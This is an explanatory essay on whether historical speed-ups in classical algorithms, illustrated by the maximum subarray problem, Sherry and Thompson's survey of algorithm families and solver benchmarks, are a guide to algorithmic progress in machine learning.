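# Do speed-ups in classical algorithms predict speed-ups in machine learning?

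## What does it mean for an algorithm to get faster?

An algorithm is a fixed sequence of steps that turns an input into an answer, such as the column-by-column addition that children learn at school. Most problems can be solved by several algorithms, and two that always return the same answer can take vastly different amounts of work. Computer scientists have spent decades looking for faster ones. For some problems they have cut the work by a factor of millions, and for others they have found almost no improvement.

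People who forecast artificial intelligence study the record of speed-ups in classical algorithms with two questions in mind, and "faster" means something different in each. The first is how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed to train machine learning systems. The second arises because a forecaster may know of a way to produce intelligence that takes an impractical amount of computation, and wonder whether that amount is any guide to how much a good method would need.

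### Counting operations

A speed-up is the number of operations (or the time) the old method needs divided by what the new method needs, for the same task on the same hardware. It usually depends on the problem size, n, which is the amount of input. For example, sorting 1,000 files alphabetically has n = 1,000.

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021), a survey of 113 algorithm families, uses that folder as an example. One way of sorting its n files might take 0.5(n² + n) operations, or 500,500 when n is 1,000. As n grows, the n² term dominates, so computer scientists drop the rest and write O(n²). This is the asymptotic complexity, which describes how the work grows with n. Doubling the number of files makes an O(n²) method do about four times the work, but an O(n) method only twice as much. O(n log n) lies in between, much closer to O(n). Here log n is roughly the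 number of times one can halve n before reaching 1, about 20 for a million.

The 0.5 that disappeared is a constant factor. Constant factors determine which method is faster on small inputs. A method that takes 100n operations is slower than one that takes n² until n passes 100, and faster by a growing margin after that.

An algorithm family is all the known algorithms for the same problem. Sherry and Thompson count 18 in the family that sorts a list by comparing its items. The first member of a family is often a brute-force algorithm, which checks every possibility, like trying every code on a three-digit lock from 000 to 999. Some problems also have a proven lower bound, a number of operations that no algorithm can get below. Finding the largest number in an unsorted list requires looking at all n numbers, so that problem has a lower bound proportional to n.

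### One problem, four algorithms

The maximum subarray problem illustrates all of these ideas in a few lines of code. The problem is to find the unbroken stretch with the largest sum in a row of numbers, some of them negative. In the row 3, −5, 4, −1, 6, −8, 2, that stretch is 4, −1, 6, which sums to 9. Ulf Grenander, a mathematician at Brown University, arrived at the problem while trying to find patterns in digitized pictures. Jon Bentley described how solving it got faster in *Algorithm Design Techniques*, a column that first appeared in 1984.

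The brute-force algorithm tries every pair of start and end points and adds up the numbers between them from scratch each time. This takes three nested loops of up to n steps each, so the running time is O(n³).

Most of this adding is repetition. The sum of the third through eighth numbers is the sum of the third through seventh plus the eighth, so a program that keeps a running total can drop the innermost loop. This reduces the running time to O(n²), which Grenander had already achieved.

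Michael Shamos, a computer scientist to whom Grenander described the problem, found the next method overnight. It cuts the row in half, so the best stretch lies entirely in the left half, entirely in the right half, or across the middle. The program finds the best crossing stretch by searching outward from the cut in both directions. Each half is a smaller copy of the original problem, so the program cuts it in half again. Each round of cutting takes about n operations and there are about log n rounds, so the running time is O(n log n).

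Jay Kadane, a statistician, heard Shamos present this at a seminar and by Bentley's account needed about a minute to beat it. His method reads the row once from left to right and keeps only two numbers: the best sum of any stretch that ends at the current position, and the best sum so far. At each position it adds the new number to the "ending here" sum, and resets that sum to zero if it has gone negative, since a stretch with a negative start would do better without it. On the row above, the "ending here" sum runs 3, 0, 4, 3, 9, 1, 3, and the largest value is the answer, 9. The cost is O(n). (Kadane later pointed out that this is Bentley's reconstruction. The version he had in mind differs only when the row contains no positive number.)

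The comparison of the four methods below assumes n = 1 million, a machine that does a billion operations a second, and constant factors of 1.

| Method | Asymptotic cost | Operations | Time | Speed-up over the previous method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | O(n³) | 10¹⁸ | about 32 years | – |
| Running totals | O(n²) | 10¹² | about 17 minutes | 1,000,000 |
| Cutting in half | O(n log n) | about 2 × 10⁷ | 0.02 seconds | about 50,000 |
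| Single scan | O(n) | 10⁶ | 0.001 seconds | about 20 |

Real programs have constant factors, and Bentley measured them. He timed all four algorithms on a VAX-11/750, a minicomputer of the period, and extrapolated to n = 1 million, where they would take 108,000 years, five months, 15 minutes and 33 seconds respectively. These times give a total speed-up of about a hundred billion, while the table implies a trillion. The tenfold difference would be large in most settings but is small next to a trillion. It arises because the single scan took 33 microseconds for each unit of n, while brute force took only 3.4 microseconds for each unit of n³.

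Bentley then tried to make constant factors matter as much as he could. He and a colleague wrote the brute-force method in tuned code for a Cray-1 supercomputer, and he ran the single scan in interpreted BASIC on a Radio Shack home computer. This made the constant factor for brute force 6.5 million times smaller than the one for the scan. The home computer still caught up at around n = 2,500, where both machines took about fifty seconds. At n = 1 million, the supercomputer would have taken 95 years and the home computer 5.4 hours.

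That contest mixes hardware with algorithms on purpose. A speed-up in the strict sense is measured on a fixed machine, and the second edition of Bentley's book, *Programming Pearls*, shows why. At n = 100,000, the brute-force program took 108 years on the VAX and fifteen days on the newer machine of the second edition. None of that roughly 2,600-fold gain came from a better algorithm. Switching from brute force to the single scan on the VAX cut the time from 108 years to 3.3 seconds.

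The asymptotic running time can't be improved further, because a correct algorithm has to read every number at least once. Before Kadane spoke up, though, the experts had guessed the lower bound wrong. *Two Kadane Algorithms for the Maximum Sum Subarray Problem* (Kadane, 2023) reports that Bentley and Shamos told the seminar they were having trouble proving that n log n was the best possible. They had trouble because the claim was false, and a long failure to find a faster algorithm does not prove that none exists.

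Grenander benefited little from the trillion-fold speed-up on the one-dimensional problem. He had posed it only to learn about the two-dimensional version, which he needed for pictures. Every algorithm known at the time for the two-dimensional version was still too slow, so he gave up on that approach.

### Total gap, single step, yearly rate

How much did the maximum subarray problem improve? There are three honest answers, and they leave very different impressions.

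The total gap is the speed-up from the first known method to the best one. Here it is the ratio of n³ to n, or n², which is a trillion at n = 1 million but only a million at n = 1,000. Because the gap depends so heavily on problem size, a figure for it is incomplete without n.

The size of a step is the speed-up that one discovery brought over the previous method. In this family the steps were factors of a million, then 50,000, then 20. Kadane's step is the famous one and reached the lower bound, but it is by far the smallest. Someone who knew only Shamos's method and Kadane's would think the problem had modest room for improvement.

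The yearly rate spreads the total gap over time. Sherry and Thompson compute it as

(operations of the old method ÷ operations of the new method)^(1/t) − 1,

where t is the number of years. They date brute force to 1977 and Kadane's method to 1982, as does Algorithm Wiki's entry *1D Maximum Subarray*. A trillion over five years is a factor of about 250 a year. But the problem did not stop existing in 1982. Spread the same trillion over the 44 years up to 2021, when Sherry and Thompson published, and the rate is 87% a year. Start the clock in 1983 and it is zero.

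Even the five years are doubtful. By Bentley's account, Shamos found his method in 1977 and showed him the problem shortly afterwards, and Kadane came up with the single scan at a seminar a few days later. Kadane remembers a seminar in the late 1970s, about five years before Bentley wrote the column. On his dating, the whole trillion-fold speed-up took about two years, or a factor of a million a year. So the yearly rate for one small, well-documented problem can be anything from no speed-up to a factor of a million, depending on the window and on whose memory one trusts, even though the total speed-up and the three steps stay the same.

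A forecast of how quickly machine learning's compute needs will fall requires a yearly rate, which is the least stable of the three quantities. The question about the impractically slow method concerns the total gap, which doesn't depend on time. A forecaster worried about a sudden jump should look at single steps. Evidence about one of these quantities is often weak evidence about the others.

### The same idea in machine learning

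Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, say that asymptotic analysis is impractical for deep learning because a task such as recognizing photographs has no exact answer to reach and no obvious problem size n. Researchers in the field have mostly reported progress as higher scores, regardless of how much computation they took. Hernandez and Brown instead fixed the score and measured how much training compute later methods needed to reach it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The fixed score was that of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time.

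The factor by which a better method cuts the training compute needed for the same performance is its compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, lay out the calculation in four steps. They had in mind techniques applied after training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, but the recipe is general:

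1. Train a model with compute C and without the new technique, and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model with the same C and with the technique.
3. Estimate the larger amount of compute, C′, that would reach this better performance without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP scores 60% on a test, and 70% with a new technique. If the old method would need 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to score 70%, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues caution that a gain of 5 on one test does not make the technique as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to help with everything, while a technique such as giving the model a calculator helps only with arithmetic.

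One can also make the comparison in the other direction and ask how much less compute the new method needs to match the old method's score. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain this way, as a function of the compute spent on the old method. Anson Ho points out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that people often conflate the two directions, although the answers may differ. The answers are the same if the gain is constant across scales, but not necessarily if it is scale-dependent, meaning that it grows with training compute. A scale-dependent gain is machine learning's closest analogue to a drop from O(n²) to O(n log n), while a constant gain is closest to a better constant factor.

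The measured rate of progress also depends on the performance level chosen, much as it depends on the choice of n for sorting. Ho reports that in one study of image classifiers, the rate differed by about a factor of ten depending on the level.

Machine learning also usually has no brute-force baseline. The record for the maximum subarray problem begins with the worst sensible method, but the record for AlexNet-level performance begins with AlexNet, which was already far better than anything before it. Hernandez and Brown argue that the progress that first makes a capability possible may be much larger than the savings that follow, and that their method cannot measure it. If they are right, measured gains in machine learning correspond to the later steps of a classical family, and nobody has observed the total improvement.

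Machine learning researchers often state yearly rates as a halving time, which is how long it takes for better methods to halve the computation needed for a fixed result. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, call this a doubling of "effective compute", because halving the compute needed has the same effect as doubling the compute available. If the halving time is h months, the yearly factor is 2^(12/h). A halving time of 8 months, which Gundlach and colleagues quote from earlier work on language models, gives 2^1.5, or 2.83 times a year. A halving time of 16 months gives 1.68. In Sherry and Thompson's percentages, a factor of 2.83 is an improvement of 183% a year, and it means that the compute needed falls by 65% each year. Over a decade, this rate compounds to a factor of about 33,000.

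The formula returns a halving time for any record, even one that contains no trend. Three discoveries between 1977 and 1982 made the maximum subarray problem about a trillion times faster to solve, which is about 40 halvings, and no further speed-up followed in the four decades to 2021. The halving time is a month and a half when measured over the first five years and 13 months when measured over all 44, which wrongly suggests a steady trend.

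Hernandez and Brown probably looked at classical problems because the machine learning record was so short. They could follow image classification from 2012 to 2019, and they list the small number of data points among the main limitations of their work. For classical problems, they could point to decades of data on chess, Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once) and commercial optimization software, including one benchmark that covered 21 years. They reasoned that long-run exponential progress in AI is more plausible if their seven years are part of a longer trend in similar optimization problems. They also passed on a warning about the older data: people notice the problems that are improving quickly, and problems that are easy to measure probably improve faster than the rest.

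## How often does a better algorithm save a great deal?

In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that gains from better algorithms had in many areas "vastly exceeded" the gains from faster processors. Its evidence was the progress of one kind of program, linear programming solvers. Sherry and Thompson examined whether such cases are typical. They found that algorithms for around half of all problems had hardly sped up, while those for about one in seven had sped up far more than hardware had.

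### How the survey worked

To avoid relying on a few famous cases, Sherry and Thompson started from the coursework of 20 leading computer science programs. They kept the 11 subfields with the most overlap between programs, including combinatorics, cryptography, robotics and bioinformatics, and chose one textbook for each subfield and decade since the 1960s. This gave them 57 textbooks, because some subfields had no early ones. They took their list of problems from the books' chapter headings and indexes. To exclude teaching exercises such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, they required at least one research paper on each problem. They then traced the history of the remaining problems through more than 1,137 papers.

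This gave them 113 algorithm families with about eight algorithms each. An algorithm counts as an improvement only if it lowers the family's asymptotic running time in the worst case, that is, on the least favorable input. The average family has had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, so only about one in five of its later algorithms was an improvement in this sense. The others may well have been useful for other reasons, such as simplicity or speed on typical inputs.

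Sherry and Thompson calculate a yearly rate by spreading the speed-up from a family's first algorithm to its best one over the years, as in the maximum subarray example. They set all constant factors to 1 and ignore the years before 1940. Without that cutoff, the average for a problem that the ancient Greeks had already solved would include two thousand years without improvement.

### The distribution

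Three families had formulas for the work required that were too different to compare, which leaves 110. Just under half of these improved little or not at all, even for problems with a billion items. Another 14% (about 15 families) improved by more than 1000% a year, which means the work shrank by a factor of more than 11 every year. The remaining families, roughly 40%, were in between.

| Problem size (n) | Median improvement per year | Halving time at that rate | Families that improved faster than hardware |
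|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 12 years | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 5 years | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 2.8 years | 43% |

The measure of hardware progress is SPECInt, a standard test of processor speed, from 1978 to 2017. Sherry and Thompson's *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier version of the survey, puts the hardware gain since 1978 at 50,000-fold, or about 32% a year if spread over those 39 years. The median algorithm family's gain exceeds the hardware gain only at n = 1.06 trillion, and few people have inputs that large.

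The earlier version gave nearly the same overall results, although it had 128 families instead of 113 and measured matrix problems by the number of rows instead of the total number of entries. It had 13% of families in the top cluster and 17%, 30% and 45% ahead of hardware, with the same three medians. The choice of measure can still matter a lot for an individual family. At n = 1 million, an algorithm that saves a factor equal to the number of rows counts as a million-fold gain under the old rule and a thousand-fold gain under the new one.

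The medians are still unreliable. Just under half of the families had improvements at or near zero, so the median family is barely outside that group, and a few more such families would lower the median sharply. Gill (2024), in *CCC @ AAAS*, summarizing a talk by Jayson Lynch of the same MIT group, reports that over half of the families showed no substantial improvement at n = 1 billion. If that is right, the median family did not improve substantially.

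### Why problem size matters so much

Nobody discovered anything between the rows of that table. The algorithms are the same in all three, and only the assumed input is bigger.

Nearest-neighbor search is the problem of finding the stored item most similar to a new one. Sherry and Thompson calculate that algorithms for this problem improved about 15-fold for 100 items and about 4 million-fold for 100 million. These figures match a drop from O(n) to O(log n), which gives a gain of n divided by log n. That gain grows almost as fast as n.

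The yearly rates also rise with n. Suppose a family's only improvement in forty years was from O(n²) to O(n). The total speed-up is n, which averages 19% a year at n = 1 thousand, 41% at 1 million and 68% at 1 billion. The family improves more slowly than hardware at the first size and faster at the other two. The survey would also count a drop from O(n^2.9) to O(n^2.8) as an improvement, but the speed-up is only a factor of 4 at 1 million and 8 at 1 billion. That averages 4% or 5% a year over forty years, and it would be slower than hardware at any realistic n.

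None of these examples comes close to the top cluster. Improving elevenfold every year for fifty years is a factor of about 10⁵², while going from O(n³) to O(n) at n = 1 billion gives only 10¹⁸. To improve that fast for decades, an algorithm family almost has to start with exponential running time, where each extra item multiplies the work, and end with polynomial running time, where the work grows like a fixed power of n. At n = 1,000, an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ operations needs about 10³⁰¹ of them, while one that takes n³ needs a billion, or about a second's work, and no plausible hardware improvement could close that gap.

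One of Sherry and Thompson's examples is the optimal binary search tree, which arranges items that a program looks up with different frequencies so that the average lookup takes as few comparisons as possible. The naive method of finding this tree takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to polynomial time, and in the same year T. C. Hu and A. C. Tucker found a method that takes O(n log n) time. As of the survey, no exact algorithm was asymptotically faster.

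### Long waits and big jumps

That history, with all its progress in one year and none in the next five decades, is extreme but not odd. If families average 1.44 improvements over several decades, a typical record is flat except for one or two jumps. Hardware speed rose smoothly over the same period. *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021), MIT's own write-up of the survey, describes the algorithmic steps as "usually large but infrequent".

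Progress in the survey comes in jumps partly because an asymptotic improvement usually removes a whole layer of repeated work, which can't be done gradually. Running totals, for example, removed the innermost loop from the maximum subarray problem. (Matrix multiplication is an exception, since researchers have lowered its exponent by small fractions.) The other reason is that the survey counts only changes in asymptotic cost. If a programmer made an O(n²) method 20% faster every year for a decade, the data would show no improvement, because the method would still be O(n²). So the survey is good evidence that asymptotic progress is jumpy, but no evidence about whether smaller gains accumulate smoothly between the jumps.

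The jumps have also become rarer. In the 1970s researchers started 23 new families and improved 34% of the existing ones, and both rates fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms may already be optimal, that the easy discoveries may already have been made, or that researchers may have moved on to approximate methods.

The first explanation has since gained support. Emily Liu and colleagues at MIT compared the best algorithms with their lower bounds. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports Liu's result as 64% of problems already solved optimally, and Gill gives 65%, but *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) gives around half. By any of these figures, at least about half of the field's standard problems have no asymptotic speed-ups left to find. They may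 still have had large speed-ups in the past. The maximum subarray problem, for example, is now solved optimally after its trillion-fold gain.

### Where the method can mislead

The biggest weakness is the choice of the first algorithm. Sherry and Thompson cite matrix chain multiplication, which means finding the order of multiplying a row of matrices that takes the fewest operations, as a family that went from exponential to polynomial time. But in Lynch's talk, as Gill reports it, the history starts in 1953 with a cubic-time algorithm, and a near-linear one follows 30 years later. Starting from the cubic algorithm, the gain at n = 1 billion is around 3 × 10¹⁶, or about 250% a year. That is still very fast, but it takes the family out of the cluster above 1000%. So whether a family belongs to the 14% can depend on whether trying every possibility counts as an algorithm.

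This situation is fairly common. At discovery, 31% of the families had exponential running time, and the first algorithm was often brute force. Nobody would have run such a method on a million items. These families help a forecaster see how far a naive method can be from a good one, but they are much weaker evidence of how quickly better algorithms reduced what people actually spent on computing.

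Another scoring rule has the opposite effect. Sherry and Thompson set the improvement to zero when a family goes from one exponential algorithm to another, and give the example of a drop from 2²ⁿ to 2ⁿ operations. This is sensible at the sizes in the survey. At n = 1 billion the ratio between the two is astronomical, but neither program would ever finish. But people with exponential problems work on much smaller ones. At n = 40 and a billion operations a second, the first algorithm takes about 38 million years and the second takes 18 minutes. Some of the families that "barely improve" may therefore have improved a great deal for their users.

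Worst-case running time is a convenient measure because most papers report it and it requires no assumptions about typical inputs. But it can be badly misleading about algorithms that people use every day. Quicksort, one of the most popular sorting methods, takes O(n²) operations in the worst case and O(n log n) on average, so by this standard it's no better than the crudest ways of sorting. Researchers have avoided this problem for solvers by timing real programs on real inputs.

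The effect of using textbooks is harder to judge, because it could bias the share of fast improvers in either direction. Textbook authors like problems with an instructive series of improving solutions, which would raise the share. But they also include basic problems that somebody solved optimally at the first attempt, which would lower it. Sherry and Thompson also leave out most special cases, such as multiplying matrices that are mostly zeros, where a specialized method may save a lot of work.

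Finally, the survey only covers problems with exact answers and algorithms that are guaranteed to find them. Detecting the edges of objects in a photograph doesn't qualify, because no definition determines which pixels are edges. Most machine learning tasks wouldn't qualify for the same reason.

### Do constant factors cancel the gains?

Sherry and Thompson tested whether algorithms with better asymptotic complexity tend to have worse constant factors, which would mean the survey overstates progress. Only 11% of the papers reported how many steps their algorithms take, so Sherry and Thompson worked out the other step counts where they could from pseudocode, the informal outline of a program that papers usually print. For example, counting sort is an O(n) algorithm with four loops over the input, so it takes 4n steps.

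They did this for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. At n = 1 million, the speed-ups were nearly identical with and without constant factors. Where an algorithm went from exponential to polynomial time, the constants even fell by 28% on average, which is trivial compared with the rest of the gain.

This is good evidence for the families it covers. Sherry and Thompson acknowledge that complicated algorithms are both more likely to have large constants and harder to count, so the other 35% may have larger constants. Fast matrix multiplication is the known bad case. Its constants are so large that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has ever implemented the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 or its successors.

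Computer scientists call such methods galactic algorithms. The blog post *Galactic Algorithms* (2010) defines one as an algorithm with wonderful asymptotic behavior that nobody ever uses to compute anything. Algorithms in other families can rely on them. For example, Li and colleagues compare algorithms for finding the shortest path between every pair of points in a network, and note that the only exact one that beats cubic time relies on fast matrix multiplication. It is unclear how many of the survey's 163 improvements are purely theoretical.

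Step counts also measure running time only roughly. In Bentley's measurements of the maximum subarray problem, the single scan took about ten times as long per step of its asymptotic count as brute force did, though both are only a few lines of code. Fetching a number from main memory can take far longer than using one already in the processor, but both count as one step.

### Memory, extra processors and approximate answers

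The MIT group has since extended the survey to some of the topics it left out. The pattern is much the same for memory and approximation, where most problems gain little and a minority gain a lot, but parallel algorithms help with a wider range of problems.

Rome and colleagues worked out how much memory more than 800 algorithms in 118 families need beyond their input and output. The families are the original 113 plus five that they added when they revised the classification. In nearly 80% of the families, memory use has not improved asymptotically since the first algorithm. The main reason may be that there was little to gain, since the best algorithm in 84% of families now needs extra memory that grows no faster than n. Lack of interest may also play a part, as only 14% of the papers that introduced an algorithm analyzed its memory use.

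The 20% of families that did improve outpaced the access speed of memory chips, which has risen by only about 3% a year since 2000. Most of them also outpaced the chips' capacity, which has grown by 24% a year. But in 17% of families, no single algorithm is best in both speed and memory use, so a programmer has to trade one for the other. This was briefly true of the maximum subarray problem. Shamos's method was faster than its predecessor but needed slightly more memory, until Kadane's method beat both.

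Parallel algorithms split the work among many processors. Tontici (2024), in *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, found that since the 1980s more problems have had parallel improvements than sequential ones. Li and colleagues report that over half of the problems have at least one parallel algorithm, and they summarize the gains as a factor of 10 to 100 on a personal computer and up to about a million on a supercomputer. These gains reduce running time, but the total number of operations stays the same or goes up, so they hardly count as speed-ups for someone forecasting how much computation a task will need. Tontici found that most parallel algorithms don't improve on the asymptotic amount of computation that existing methods need.

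Approximation does reduce the work. The traveling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops, and every known exact algorithm for it takes exponential time. Solving one instance with 85,900 stops exactly took 136 years of processor time, even with analysis tailored to that instance. An approximate algorithm can find a route up to 1.5 times as long as the shortest one in O(n³) time, where n is the number of stops.

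Li and colleagues collected 332 approximation algorithms for 118 problems to see how often accepting an approximate answer saves a lot of computation. Approximation has substantially improved the asymptotic running time for about a fifth of the problems. It gives polynomial-time algorithms for between a quarter and a third of the problems that no known exact algorithm solves in polynomial time, and it raises the share of problems with a linear-time algorithm from 35% to 43%. But when Li and colleagues converted the gains into yearly rates, 85% to 90% of problems showed no noticeable speed-up from approximation at any of the problem sizes or error levels they tried. Several others gained more than 1000% a year, and very few fell in between.

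This is partly a matter of definition. For 60 of the 118 problems, there were no approximation algorithms to collect. Some of these problems ask a yes-or-no question, which has no "nearly right" answer, and others hadn't attracted enough interest from researchers.

Li and colleagues argue that neural networks produce approximate answers, so if few classical problems have good approximations with guarantees, many of the functions that networks learn will probably lack guarantees too. That seems right, but it's an argument about reliability more than speed. A learned method can be fast and useful on typical inputs without any guarantee for the worst one, and the survey's worst-case approach doesn't measure that.

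### Can automated search make large savings routine?

People found all of the algorithms discussed so far. More recently, researchers have also used language models to search for algorithms. Google DeepMind did this with FunSearch (2023) and extended the idea in AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary coding agent (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). If such systems could find big speed-ups on demand, the historical record would be a poor guide to the future.

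AlphaEvolve works by trial and error on a large scale. A person supplies instructions, some initial code and an evaluator, a program that scores every candidate. A language model then modifies some of the better programs. The system compiles and scores the new versions and adds the best correct ones to the pool for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later study that applied the system to mathematics, compares this loop to natural selection.

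The published speed-ups are modest compared with those in the survey. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a speed-up of up to 32.5% for its implementation of FlashAttention, a low-level routine in the transformer models behind modern chatbots. According to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, AlphaEvolve also made a matrix multiplication routine for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster. *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math* adds that better scheduling freed up 0.7% of Google's total computing resources. The two routines became roughly 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast.

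The 23% speed-up cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%. A routine that runs 1.23 times as fast saves about 19% of its own time, so this one must have taken only about 5% of the total. The same limit applies to the giant speed-ups in the classical record, since even a trillion-fold speed-up of one step in a larger program saves no more time than that step used to take.

These gains wouldn't appear in Sherry and Thompson's data, because they come from better use of the hardware and don't change how the amount of work grows with n. The nearest thing to an asymptotic result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. The Decoder reports that it needs 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

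Saving one multiplication in 49 is a 2% gain, but the saving compounds if we treat a big matrix as a 4×4 grid of blocks, each block as a 4×4 grid of smaller blocks, and so on. If we count only multiplications, the speed-up over Strassen would be a factor of about 1.11 for matrices with a thousand rows and 1.23 for matrices with a million. This improvement still would not be a new step in the survey, because the galactic algorithms already need asymptotically fewer operations.

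AlphaEvolve's most quoted success rate comes from a set of mathematical problems, on which it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. Many of these problems have nothing to do with speed. In one, AlphaEvolve beat the best known result by finding an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere of the same size in 11-dimensional space. The 20% is therefore not the chance that a search finds a faster algorithm.

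For software, we don't have a success rate. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, counted successful applications to thirteen mathematical problems, variants of matrix multiplication and a handful of practical problems at Google. At the time, nobody outside the company could use the system. A list of successes chosen by the developer can show that a search sometimes works, but not how often.

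Others have since built similar open-source systems, and the range of applications has grown. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), for instance, applies the system to software for computing with encrypted data on Google's AI chips. This too is mostly an attempt to improve code that experts have already worked on, where the room for improvement is probably small. A fairer test of whether automated search can produce the large speed-ups seen in classical algorithms would use problems for which people have only a crude first algorithm, and would count the failures.

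## How much faster are new solvers on the same machine?

A company that schedules the same fleet of trucks every morning cares much more about how long its program takes on that fleet than about operation counts for the worst possible input. The direct way to measure improvement in running time is to time an old copy of the program against a new one on the same computer.

If an old computer still works too, the old and new programs can each be timed on both the old and new machines. Suppose the old program takes 1,000 minutes on the old machine and 50 on the new one, while the new program takes one minute on the new machine. The hardware then accounts for a factor of 20 and the algorithm for a factor of 50, which multiply to the total speed-up of 1,000. These factors hold for both programs and both machines only if the new program takes 20 minutes on the old machine. If it takes 100, perhaps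 because it needs more memory than the old machine has, the algorithm's factor is only 10 on the old machine and the hardware's factor is 100 for the new program. The total is still 1,000, but there is no single correct way to divide it between hardware and algorithm.

Researchers have compared old and new solvers on the same machine for three kinds of problem. Linear programming finds the quantities that maximize or minimize a weighted sum, such as profit, subject to limits on other weighted sums. Mixed-integer programming also requires some of the quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send out. Boolean satisfiability is the problem of determining whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. Linear programming can be solved in polynomial time, but every known algorithm for the other two takes exponential time in the worst case.

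### The 43,000-fold claim

The most frequently repeated figure about solvers comes from a sidebar in *Designing a Digital Future*, the 2010 President's Council report. A production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988, with the computers and linear programming algorithms of the day, took about a minute in 2003. The council attributed a factor of about 1,000 of this 43-million-fold improvement to processors and 43,000 to algorithms. It credited the example to Martin Grötschel, an optimization researcher in Berlin.

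The measurement almost certainly came from Robert Bixby, the founder of two leading commercial solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi. Grötschel acknowledges in his lecture slides on linear programming that he took much of the information, and some of the slides, from Bixby. Bixby (2017), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, presents a matching test on a production planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In November 2002 he started the 1988 version of CPLEX on a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, and it finished after 29.8 days. The 1997 version took 1.5 hours. The 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version.

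The algorithm factor was measured on a single machine, but the 82-year figure is not a measurement. Somebody probably got it by multiplying Bixby's measured time of 29.8 days by 1,000, a round estimate of hardware progress, which gives 81.6 years. A computer from 1988 would probably not have had enough memory for the problem.

The bigger limitation is that this was one problem, and Bixby's broader tests found much smaller gains. Bixby (2002), in *Solving Real-World Linear Programs*, estimated that machines and algorithms had each made solving about 1,000 times faster since the late 1980s. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, updated the factors for 1988 to 2004 to 3,300 for algorithms and 1,600 for machines. He ran three algorithms on each problem and counted only the fastest. By these figures, the planning model gained about 13 times as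 much from algorithms as the average problem. They still support the council's conclusion that algorithms improved more than hardware, but by a factor of about two instead of 43.

The gain also depended on problem size, as it does for textbook algorithms. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports, in its summary of the earlier studies, that linear programs became 2.3 times faster to solve on average between 1997 and 2001, but more than 20 times faster if they had over 500,000 rows.

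### A factor of 29,000 or a factor of 68

For mixed-integer programming, the published averages disagree far more. In late 2007 Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, going back to 1991, on 1,892 real problems, using identical computers and a time limit of 30,000 seconds. He compared each version with the next using the geometric mean, the usual average for factors (the nth root of the product of n factors). Then he multiplied these averages together and got a total speed-up of over 29,000. The council's report quotes this result too, as roughly 30,000. But Koch and colleagues report that when Andrea Lodi compared the first and last of these versions directly on 1,734 problems, the geometric mean speed-up was 67.9.

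The two methods would agree if every comparison used the same problems, because the geometric means of the steps would then multiply exactly to the geometric mean of the whole. But Bixby left out of each step any problem that neither version could solve. In the early steps this must have been most of the library, since the 1991 version solved only 15% of the 1,852 problems in Lodi's test within the time limit, against 67% for the 2007 version. The chain of averages therefore treats the gain on the minority of problems that could be solved as if every problem had shared it, and Bixby himself calls the resulting factor of 29,000 "projected". The direct comparison instead understates the speed-up, because it assumes that the 1991 version would have finished at 30,000 seconds whenever it ran out of time, so the factor of 68 is a minimum for Lodi's problems.

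Hernandez and Brown regard Bixby's series as conservative because time limits understate the older solvers' running times. That is true of each step, but the problems he left out may not have been improving as quickly as the ones he kept. They also point out that Bixby was running a solver company and had an incentive to show a lot of progress. His later figures for the gain from Gurobi 1.0 to Gurobi 5.0 are also inconsistent, at a factor of 16.2 in 2012 and 9.3 in his 2017 slides.

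I would not base a yearly rate on either total. Over 16 years, a factor of 68 works out to 30% growth a year, and a factor of 29,000 works out to 90%.

### Twenty years of solvers on one computer

Koch and colleagues tried to avoid these difficulties by comparing two periods directly and keeping the unsolved problems separate. For each problem, their "old" solver was the fastest of three programs from 2000 to 2003, and their "new" solver was the fastest of five from 2017 to 2020. They reasoned that a user who has several solvers would want the best one for each problem.

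Koch and colleagues took most of their linear programs from a standard public benchmark and added three large energy models because no benchmark had used them before. Their mixed-integer problems came from the 2003, 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB, a public library of test problems. They removed problems that were too quick to time properly, and mixed-integer problems that the new solvers could not finish in six hours.

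An old version of CPLEX ran 21 times faster on average on a modern desktop processor than on an 870 MHz Pentium III. This hardware gain ranged from 16 to nearly 47 times across the 33 linear programs tested. A second test, with a different algorithm, gave an average gain of about 20 times, but only half that when the processor's other cores were busy.

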